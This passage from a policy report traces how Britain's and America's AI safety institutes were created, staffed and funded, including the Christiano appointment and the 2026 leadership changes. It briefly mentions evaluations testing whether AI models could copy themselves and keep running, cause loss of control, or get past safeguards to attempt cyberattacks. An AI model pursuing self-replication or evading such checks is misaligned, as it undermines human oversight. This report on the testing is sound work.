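They had also reached him before then. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports that Altman visited Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing fake of his own voice. Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI was an existential threat. Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, told Britain's most senior civil servant that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks the models might pose. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

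If executives from the same companies alarmed both governments, starting with the US government, the two institutes could be similar without either government having copied the other. The British institute would then be weaker evidence that the United States needed an example to follow, and stronger evidence that pressure from inside the companies could lead more than one country to create such a body.

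Not every company pushed in this direction. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI". But in the official press release for the institute's launch, he said he looked forward to working with it. Companies' public endorsements are therefore a poor guide to what they told ministers in private.

Scientists outside the companies also warned the government. After ChatGPT's release, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a Cabinet Office minister that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, carried huge risks. One person at the meeting recalled that his most pressing worry was AI that could persuade people to act, as Donald Trump's tweets had before the attack on the US Capitol. Hinton's motive fits the definition of the safety community, although he had spent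 most of his career building AI.

The clearest public sign of the community's influence is in the speech that announced the institute. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. He then argued that leaders had to act when so many of the biggest AI developers were giving such warnings. The Center had gathered the signatures, but much of their weight with Sunak came from those of the companies' leaders, whom he already knew.

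The statement may have affected Sunak earlier. According to TIME, he asked the company heads at the May meeting why they had signed it. But the Center published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it in advance, or the people who spoke to TIME may have confused two conversations. Either way, the taskforce had been working on safety for four months by October, so the quotation is better evidence of how he justified the institute than of why he wanted it.

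### The people who built the taskforce

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science and technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Eleven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce had researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and three organizations in the safety community: the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its partners included ARC Evals (now METR), which tested whether models could copy themselves and keep running without help.

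The taskforce's advisory board included Christiano, later head of safety at the US institute; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jeff Alstott, the RAND researcher who reportedly helped draft EO 14110, was also working with the taskforce. Without the safety community, the British and American efforts would therefore both have lacked some of the same people.

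These people show that the community shaped the British tests and provided many of the testers. They are weaker evidence of why Britain had a taskforce at all, because most of them arrived after Sunak had turned it towards safety. Rajkumar joined the department in April, and Hogarth credits him with having "materially influenced" Britain's investments in AI safety. Whether he counts as someone the community placed depends on his motives and how he got the job, but Hogarth describes him in his report only as a technical expert who had paused a PhD.

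Hogarth is hard to classify as well. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the job. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion, according to The New York Times. When he was appointed, he described AI safety as a field that had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". That view is common in the safety community, but a technology investor who knew the industry well could also have reached it on his own.

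### Sunak's own reasons

Sunak had spent time in Silicon Valley and, in Dunn's account, understood the new technology better than most British politicians. In Sunak (2023), *PM London Tech Week speech*, he said he wanted Britain to remain one of the world's technology capitals. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Britain had no leading model of its own, so it had a better chance of leading the discussion of AI than of leading the industry.

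Sunak also had an election to fight. In *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, Nover reports that Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, said Sunak needed the summit to "project success at home" at a time of dire polling. An institute suited a Conservative prime minister who didn't want new rules for business. In his October speech, Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, and offered government testing as the alternative. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, an argument that could have come from intelligence officials.

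People outside the safety community also wanted a public laboratory. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank with interests well beyond AI, proposed one called Sentinel, according to the Effective Altruism Forum page *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*. Sentinel would develop ways to interrogate, interpret and control advanced AI systems. So a body like the one Sunak created was within the range of ordinary British policy ideas.

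Most of these motives explain why he wanted Britain to lead on AI, but not why he chose safety. The April taskforce already served his economic aims, and he could have held a summit about growth or public services. Between April and June, someone convinced him that advanced AI was dangerous enough to need government testing, and the evidence is strongest for the company heads.

If the safety community excludes company staff, Sunak probably had enough reason to create some kind of testing institute without the community's advocacy. Without the researchers the community supplied, the institute would probably have taken longer to set up, and it might have relied more on GCHQ and security consultants. Without ARC Evals and similar groups, it might not have had tests for self-replication and loss of control. If the community includes safety-minded company heads, it had a large part in creating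 the British institute, and the same people would be partly responsible for any American copy.

### Institutes in other countries

A sceptic could point out that several governments have set up institutes without much of a safety community at home. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, October 2024) compared seven jurisdictions and called the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave", because all three were technical government bodies that concentrated on evaluating advanced AI and had no power to regulate it. By May 2026, according to The New York Times, Australia, China and India also had similar institutes.

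The table draws mainly on these two sources. Its column on safety communities is a rough judgement of how many specialised organisations and researchers each place has, because there is no agreed way to count them.

| Place | When the body began | Budget | Local safety community | Does it test models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | £100 million at first, £360 million by 2026 | Large | Yes, including before release |
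| United States | November 2023 | About $10 million a year | Largest | Yes, including before release |
| Japan | February 2024 | Unclear | Small | Yes |
| European Union | Early 2024, as the AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | Medium | Yes, and it also regulates |
| Singapore | May 2024, in a centre funded since 2022 | $37 million to set up | Small | Yes, at least in joint exercises |
| Canada | Funding announced in April 2024 | C$50 million | Medium | Planned as of 2024 |
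| France | By October 2024 | Unclear | Small | Part of its role |
| South Korea | By late 2024 | Unclear | Small | Unclear |
| India | By May 2026 | Unclear | Small | Unclear |
| Australia | 2026 | Unclear | Small | It works with the UK on evaluation methods |

China is missing from the table because the sources describe it so differently. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that a Chinese "AI Safety Network" had little government involvement, and doubted that it added anything to the work its members would have done anyway.

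Japan had an institute within about three months of the Bletchley summit, and Singapore within seven. Neither needed a large safety community at home, so a government can evidently adopt the idea once another has tried it. These cases make it more plausible that the United States would have followed Britain even without the AI safety community, but they don't show whether Britain would have gone first.

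The safety community may matter more for what an institute does than for whether it exists. Britain and the United States have the largest safety communities and the best-documented programmes of testing models before release. But Britain also has Google DeepMind, and the United States has most of the other leading developers, so both governments had more models to test and better access to them.

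Governments gave their institutes different work where fears of catastrophe had less influence. Araujo and colleagues noted that France emphasised innovation more, and that Indian discussions prioritised AI's effects on health, education and agriculture. India's institute works through universities, companies and international organisations, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. An American institute created without the safety community might similarly have had the same name but concentrated on standards or help for industry.

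### Why ten institutes are not ten independent cases

If ten countries had each invented an AI safety institute independently, we could compare those with strong safety communities to those without. But if nine of them copied the tenth, we could learn no more from all ten than from one. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist who objected that societies with the same custom might have borrowed it from each other.

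The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the British institute as the model for those of the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Araujo and colleagues trace all three first-wave institutes to the British process that led to the Bletchley summit, though they do not try to explain why such institutes arose. In 2025 Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the British institute, travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, and Australia opened an institute the next year. In May 2026 the British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in early 2025, agreed to share research with the Australian one.

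Diplomacy gave governments another reason to create an institute, whatever they thought about catastrophic risk, because a country with one had something to contribute at international meetings on AI safety. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, according to GZERO Media's *National safety institutes assemble*. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

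Just before the San Francisco meeting, the AI Security Institute counted ten such bodies in the network. The British model had spread less widely than that, since Australia was already a member but did not open its institute until 2026, and Singapore had given the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre. Governments were joining the network, and in some cases giving an office a new title, before they had anything like the British testing programme.

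Reich, who helped launch the network, described a disagreement over whether it should be a group of democracies or an open scientific network that could include China. The first members were nearly all American allies or partners, so membership probably resulted as much from foreign policy as from any local campaign for AI safety.

The European Union's AI Office is the most independent case, because EU officials began planning how to govern AI in 2021 and set up the office to carry out a law, the AI Act. A regulator that enforces rules on powerful models needs some way to evaluate them, so a government can start testing models because of legislation, without a summit or a British example. But the United States had no comparable law, and safety groups' influence on the European rules would need a separate investigation.

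Singapore's centre also provides a little independent evidence, because it received its first funding in 2022. It began as a research body for trust in digital technology, and the government later added AI safety to its work. NIST could have developed similarly, from general work on trustworthy AI to an office with "safety" in its name.

Britain has remained an example for others. In April 2026 its institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The institute published its findings within six days of the model's announcement. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries then wanted to learn from it (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). By May the Trump administration was considering rules for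 vetting AI models, and The New York Times reported that these had some similarities to the British approach. If the United States had never opened its own institute in 2023, American officials could still have copied Britain's in 2026, provided that Britain had built one without the safety community's help.

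## Who was appointed to run the institute

Britain filled its taskforce with researchers from AI companies and safety groups. The United States first put a White House economic adviser and a measurement scientist in charge of its institute, and added a well-known safety researcher two months later. The American appointments all came after the government had announced the institute, so they can't have caused its creation. They may have influenced what it tested, how soon it began and whether companies cooperated. Officials may also have been readier to promise an institute in 2023 because they already knew of people who could run its tests.

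### The first two leaders

In February 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer. Neither came from the safety community, and Kelly would have been a surprising choice if that community had been picking the director. She had degrees in law and social policy, and her White House work included financial regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* credits her with the "domestic components" of EO 14110, such as promoting competition, protecting privacy and supporting workers. These were the parts of the order furthest from catastrophic risk, although she had also helped lead talks with allies on AI governance.

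Tabassi had led the work on the AI RMF and had been an associate director of the NIST laboratory that tests face recognition software. Her new duties included shaping efforts to evaluate large language models and other AI models, and Kelly also listed evaluating models among the institute's tasks. Both statements came before the institute's agreement with Britain in April and before it had announced a safety researcher, so neither event can have introduced the idea that the institute would evaluate models. But the wording left unclear who would run the tests. Tabassi was to work "at NIST and with the broader AI community", which could have meant that outsiders would run them while NIST advised.

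### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The institute's next senior recruit, Paul Christiano, was much more controversial. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make future AI systems act in line with human interests, and had launched the testing project that became METR. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should be a priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that the government had rushed him through the hiring process, and Raimondo had reportedly chosen him herself.

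VentureBeat's report is poor evidence of a revolt. It relied on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation, and did not specify whether they worked at NIST. It also did not say how many people were threatening to leave, so there could have been only two unhappy employees. VentureBeat had asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had received no replies by publication. Tabassi, who had as much reason as anyone at NIST to resent an outsider taking over model testing, was still presenting the institute's plans alongside Kelly in June. Some scientists probably did object, because critics elsewhere were making the same complaint under their own names.

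Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, defended the choice in the same article. He pointed out that the executive order had told NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and called Christiano "extremely qualified" for this. Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science, so the praise makes sense only if it refers to skill at finding out what models can do rather than knowledge of weapons. Kaushik also thought the quick hire deserved celebration, given the order's tight deadlines.

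But Kaushik sympathised with the scientists too. He said NIST was used to well-grounded measurement and was now in "uncharted territory" with a programme for evaluating hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it made NIST's best scientists quit.

Raimondo still announced Christiano's appointment on 16 April. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an "AI 'doomer'" because he had once estimated a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom. Slashdot's headline, *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, misstated his job, since Kelly ran the institute. NIST's staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), lists him as the institute's head of AI safety. Tabassi remained chief technology officer.

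Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Ars Technica that the underlying problem behind the appointment was that the executive order had directed NIST "to worry about these fantasy scenarios." Bender and Kaushik disagreed about whether Christiano should have the job, but both thought that the order gave NIST certain dangers to work on and that this work called for somebody like him. If they were right, his appointment was mostly a result of the safety community's earlier influence on the order, or of the security concerns that the order also reflected.

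### One safety researcher among seven leaders

Raimondo named four other people on the same day. The table is based on the February announcement and on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Its last column gives a judgement of each person's main background.

| Person | Role at the institute | Earlier work | Main background |
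|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Economic policy adviser to Biden | White House |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Led the AI RMF | NIST |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Founded the Alignment Research Center; ran a team at OpenAI | Safety community |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Ran an AI division at the University of Southern California; managed military and intelligence research programmes | Government research |
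| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Helped run the Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration | Commerce Department |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford professor who writes on ethics and technology | AI ethics |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office | White House |

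By this count, two of the seven leaders came from the White House, and one each came from the safety community, NIST and AI ethics. Some of them could go in another row. Latonero could count towards NIST or AI ethics, because he had worked on the AI RMF at NIST, advised the Partnership on AI and consulted for the UN's human rights office. Even if Reich counts as part of the safety community because he served on GiveWell's board, that community had only two of the seven posts, and Reich's job was to bring in the views of civil society groups.

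The institute's leaders don't appear to have been the safety community's choice. The Commerce Department seems to have wanted people who could manage a new office, deal with allies and reassure critics who cared more about present harms than about catastrophe.

But the count understates Christiano's importance, because he had the job that matters most for the counterfactual. The department announced that he would "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", concentrating on abilities that could threaten national security. Its February announcement was less clear that the institute's own staff would run the tests. The department may have already decided that they would and needed someone to do it, or officials may have become more ambitious once they knew they could get Christiano. The announcements fit either explanation, but a dated job description or hiring memo could show which is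 right.

The two announcements name only the leaders, so the engineers and scientists under them are harder to classify. Kelly told CSIS that the institute had hired from leading safety labs, which suggests that Christiano was not the only one with this background, but the remark is too vague to show how many others there were.

### What Christiano could have changed

Christiano's influence is easiest to imagine in the test of whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do AI development, because a security official would have been less likely to request it. But the British institute was testing the same model for the same ability, so the American institute might have included the test for a joint exercise, whoever was in charge.

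Christiano may also have made it easier for the institute to reach agreements with companies. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and the first companies to give the institute access were OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. A company might worry less about sharing an unreleased model if it knows the person who will test it.

But the companies had their own reasons to agree, and Anthropic had asked for tests of this kind at NIST a year before Christiano arrived. The pattern of agreements is therefore only weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if a company had refused access until Christiano took over the tests.

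### NIST's plan to pay outside researchers

NIST seems to have looked outside for expertise from the start. On 2 November 2023, the day after the government announced the institute, NIST staff told aides to the House Science Committee that the agency intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. The staff did not describe any competition or public notice, according to Heather Vaughan, the committee's spokesperson, quoted in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023). Vaughan added that NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting about the institute on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

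An AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company told Politico anonymously that one of the groups was RAND, whose staff had also helped with EO 14110. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made".

Three Republicans and three Democrats on the committee wrote to NIST on 14 December. Their letter mentioned RAND only in its footnotes, which cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. The members complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They wanted NIST to avoid paying for research that used invalid tests or methods kept secret by companies, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency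 in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023).

Two months later, three of the six members, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, signed a request for another $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). This is useful evidence for the counterfactual, because it shows that an institute had backers in Congress who openly doubted the quality of the AI safety field, which was supposed to supply its methods.

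The planned grants, however, are some evidence that the safety community's expertise mattered. NIST had chosen two recipients by the day after the announcement, so it had probably been considering them for some time. If one was RAND, then NIST expected from the beginning to rely on an organisation with close ties to the safety community and its main funder. That would make it more plausible that officials promised an institute partly because they knew where to find help. But the claim that RAND was a recipient comes from two anonymous people, and NIST was short of staff and would have needed outside researchers in any case.

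### Whether others could have run the tests

One argument that the institute's tests depended on the safety community is that such tests are hard to do well. If a model fails to break into a practice network, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt or the wrong tools. Testers therefore need experience in getting a model to perform at its best, and by early 2024 few people had this experience with frontier models. Many of those who did worked for AI companies and would have had a conflict of interest in testing their employers' products. Much of the remaining experience was in groups such as METR, which researchers and donors had built because they feared a catastrophe. Without these groups, NIST would have had far fewer people to hire and less published work to learn from.

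The argument is persuasive for 2024 but weaker over a longer period, because other people could have learned to run such tests. Much of the testing procedure is ordinary software engineering, and NIST had tested companies' software for decades. University researchers who didn't need a government job had already built the hacking challenges the institute used, and other agencies could lend specialists, as they did for the test of o1.

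Demand would also have produced more testers. Even if nobody had feared a catastrophe, the companies' July 2023 promise of outside testing would have created work for security consultants, who were already paid to break into their clients' systems. Some people in the safety community would have gone into other branches of computer science instead, and a few of those might have ended up testing models for companies or the government.

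It is hard to estimate how long this would have taken. In their December letter, the House members warned that developing new evaluations for successive generations of language models "could itself take years", according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). The institute published its first test of a frontier model 11 months after the letter and seven months after Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment. The comparison is not quite fair to the members, because the institute saved time by using public benchmarks instead of developing all of its tests itself. But an experienced tester also helps by knowing which benchmarks to use and how far to trust them.

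Without the community's people, the institute could probably still have tested models for hacking and biology, but perhaps six months to two years later. Tests of whether a model could copy itself or speed up AI research would probably have taken longer, since fewer people outside the community saw any need for them. Nobody has measured these delays, and the estimate depends mostly on how quickly one thinks NIST could have retrained its own scientists.

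Even the shorter delay could have mattered. The institute published its first test nine weeks before Trump returned to office and revoked EO 14110. A six-month delay would have left it with no published test of a frontier model to show the new administration.

### The directors of 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration had to find a new head for the institute, by then called CAISI. The administration's choices give a rough idea of whom a government with little sympathy for the safety community would appoint.

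Its first choice was Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. He held the job for four days in April, according to a letter from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a legal battle with the administration because it had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

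The Commerce Department gave a gentler account. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell writes that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department selected someone else. In both accounts, officials picked Burns and then changed their minds within days.

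This report's definition of the safety community leaves out company staff, so Burns's time at OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't make him a member. His selection is better evidence about who was available to test frontier models. More than two years after the institute began, and under a president who had revoked the order behind it, when officials needed someone to run those tests, they still first chose a person from the companies that build the models.

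The choice of Chris Fall to replace him shows that they were willing to manage without such a person. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research. He was an experienced manager of government science, but his published career includes no work at a frontier AI company or a safety group.

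Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reports that, according to a Commerce official, his appointment had always been temporary. Khanna's letter first says that Fall resigned, but later cites public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both him and Burns. Commerce's account is slightly more plausible because the department had a successor ready, although only an acting one.

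That successor was Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier and now led both NIST and CAISI. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). Commerce expected to announce a permanent CAISI director within weeks, but there was still none on 8 November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described Raman's post as acting.

The body kept testing models through these changes. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. So by 2026 the work did not require a director from the safety community. This is weaker evidence about whether it required one in 2024, because Fall and Raman took over an office that already had staff, methods and a British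 partner, while Christiano and his colleagues had started with very little of this.

The 2026 appointments also show that the same background could help or harm a candidate depending on who was in power. In 2024 Raimondo appointed Christiano despite complaints about his links to effective altruism. In 2026, according to the Washington Post, Burns lost the directorship because of his job at Anthropic. The objection to Burns, though, seems to have been about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon rather than any belief about catastrophic risk.

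Raman's title may now be a poor guide to who is in charge. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the body, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross is the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the body, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Information did not name the three, so it is unclear whether any of them joined in Christiano's time.

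## The institute's early funding

When Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, Congress had not yet given the institute any money. A month later, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million a year on it, and the limit was still $10 million in fiscal 2026. Governments usually pay for what they want, so a budget this small might mean that hardly anyone wanted the institute, which would make the safety community's input look more important. It might also mean that the institute was so cheap that nobody had to press very hard for it, which would make that input look less important.

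### The record from 2024 to 2027

Raimondo announced the institute a month into fiscal 2024, which began on 1 October 2023.

| Fiscal year | Money for the institute | Source of the money | NIST's whole laboratory budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | NIST's existing research budget | $857.2 million, down from $890.5 million |
| 2024 | $10 million more, awarded in July | Technology Modernization Fund | |
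| 2025 | Up to $10 million | NIST's existing research budget | $857.2 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Part of at least $55 million for AI at NIST | $843.9 million |
| 2027 | $28 million requested | Undecided in November 2026 | $729.2 million requested |

The first request for funding came from two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell. In a letter of 5 January 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), they asked for $10 million to establish the institute, which they called a "cost-effective strategy" for keeping the American lead in AI. They mentioned risks only in general terms. Members of the House made a similar request the next month.

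The senators also said they understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, set up a joint research centre and support the consortium. So three months before Raimondo announced Paul Christiano's appointment, NIST was already planning to recruit people who knew how to test models. This makes it less likely that the institute got the idea of testing when Christiano arrived, although officials may already have had him in mind.

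Congress agreed to the funding in March. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called the money a "strong down payment" and said he had fought for it, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. He correctly gave the sum as "up to $10 million", but the four senators welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

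### Whether Congress funded the institute

Reich, by contrast, said that Congress never authorised or funded the institute, which had to rely on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget.

Most of the disagreement comes from the words "up to." In an appropriation, they set a maximum. The agency may spend less than that amount, or nothing, and the money comes out of a larger sum it receives anyway. "No less than" sets a minimum that the agency has to spend. Congress can also add new money for a purpose, but it did not do this for the institute in 2024.

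*NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides that a NIST official presented to the agency's advisers that June, confirms that the institute's money came from NIST's basic research funds. NIST was "reprogramming" up to $10 million of those funds, or moving them to a different use. Congress had already cut the research funds by about 4% that year, so the transfer further reduced the money available to NIST's other laboratories.

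Reich was right that Congress had passed no law establishing the institute, and that it used money NIST would otherwise have spent on something else. But he went too far in denying that Congress funded it at all, because Congress had named the institute in its spending deal and approved $10 million for it. The senators were describing that same $10 million in the way that reflected best on them.

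Advocates often added that Congress had cut NIST's total budget by more than 10% in the same year. The total did fall, from $1,627 million to $1,460 million, but NIST's own science was hurt less than that suggests. Much of the total is money that NIST passes on to local projects chosen by members of Congress, and the largest cut was to construction projects of this kind. NIST's buildings budget also fell by about a third.

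Even so, NIST was short of money. Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) reports that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House hearing in May 2024 that the cuts had led to a hiring freeze and that NIST had let go of students and postdoctoral researchers. She said NIST would meet its deadlines under EO 14110 but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the institute.

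### The Technology Modernization Fund

In July, the Technology Modernization Fund, which is separate from NIST's budget, awarded the institute $10 million. This doubled the most the institute could spend that year. Congress created the fund in 2017 to help federal agencies replace old technology, and gave it an extra $1 billion in 2021, as MeriTalk reported. A board of government technology officials chooses which projects it supports.

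GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) explains that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them. A central testing office would fill this gap, and the fund's managers hoped it would save the government billions of dollars. These were the board's reasons for funding the institute, and they had little to do with catastrophe.

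Here the government was acting as a customer, much as it does when it buys face recognition software that NIST has tested. This suggests some demand for AI testing that did not depend on the safety community, but the evidence is modest because anyone applying to a fund for modernising government technology would stress the benefits to government technology. The institute also spent much of that autumn testing Claude and o1 for dangerous abilities, which are not the main concern of an agency buying office software.

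### The larger sum that never came

The Biden administration asked for much more in its fiscal 2025 budget, published in March 2024. The figures cited for this request measure different things. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), the agency already had $35.0 million for AI work and wanted another $47.7 million, for a total of $82.7 million. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and NIST did not specify how much of the increase would go to the institute.

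The White House budget listed $65 million for AI across the Commerce Department, probably including NIST's increase. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group, then attributed $50 million to the institute alone in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). This appears to be NIST's $47.7 million, rounded up and credited entirely to the institute.

NIST wanted the increase to pay for 44 new posts: 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists, 10 social scientists, and eight managers and support staff. The list included no biologists or chemists, though NIST already employed both. The institute was to "conduct evaluations", write guidelines and build benchmarks.

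The Senate's appropriations committee approved NIST's request in full, while the House proposal gave NIST as a whole $83.5 million less than requested, according to Robusto's memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*. Congress never settled the difference and instead passed a continuing resolution, a law that extends the previous year's funding. NIST operated under it for all of fiscal 2025. The laboratory budget stayed at $857.2 million, and the institute stayed under its $10 million ceiling.

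Congress had a better chance to fund the institute generously in fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee announced $1.847 billion for NIST, an increase over 2025, and said it had rejected the Trump administration's proposal to cut the agency's research and standards work by $150 million. But nearly all of the increase went to local projects, and the laboratory budget fell slightly. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI. Unlike NIST's other AI work, the institute had no guaranteed minimum.

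The latest budget request is the first to propose a large increase for the institute by name. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reported in June that the administration wanted to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory budget by 14%. The extra money would pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for studying the best Chinese models.

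The Senate's draft spending bills did not appear until 12 November, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* for the American Institute of Physics. The government was then running on another continuing resolution, due to expire on 11 December, and funding levels for 2027 were still unsettled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

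### Comparison with Britain

Britain started its taskforce with £100 million, or about $125 million at the 2023 exchange rate. The American institute could spend at most $20 million in its first year, including the modernisation award. By 2026 Britain's figure had risen to £360 million, or $450 million at the same rate. The American ceilings for fiscal 2024 to 2026 and the modernisation award total $40 million, about an eleventh of Britain's figure, though the American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's.

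The comparison is rough. Britain's first £100 million was for a taskforce whose original plans included pilots in public services, and the two totals may not cover the same years. The American institute also borrowed experts from the National Security Agency and other departments, who don't appear in its budget. But no reasonable correction would close the gap. The difference in funding may help explain why Britain wrote many of its own tests in 2024 while the Americans relied mostly on public ones.

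The funding gap also makes it harder to believe that the White House created the institute mainly to compete with Britain. A government trying to outdo Sunak's institute would probably have found more than $10 million, though that amount could have been enough for one that needed something to announce at his summit.

### Staff on loan

Reich was about the fifth person the institute hired, and Stanford lent him to it during his sabbatical. He joked that one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. He recalled that foreigners were baffled that an outside organisation could pay someone to work full-time for the US government.

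Such loans usually rely on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits for a limited time. The person keeps their job with their original employer, and the two employers agree whether the agency will repay all, part or none of the salary. Ben Buchanan seems to have come to the White House under the same act.

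These staff loans let an office with little money grow without asking Congress for more. They also give outsiders some influence over which offices grow, because a university or foundation can make a specialist affordable by paying the salary. If the safety community had paid for several of the institute's early testers, losing that money would have hurt a small office far more than a well-funded one.

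Reich's case doesn't show that this happened, because Stanford is not a safety organisation and he was not one of the testers. A list of the institute's staff in 2024, with who paid each salary, would show how much the institute depended on outside money.

### Attempts to write the institute into law

An appropriation lasts for a fixed period. To give the institute a permanent legal basis, Congress would have to pass an authorising law that establishes it and sets out its duties. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can reorganise or close it much as Raimondo opened it.

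In April 2024, Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, with Senators Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, introduced the first bill to write the institute into law, but Congress did not pass it. After the institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, senators introduced another bill, S. 3952, which begins with a section on the center.

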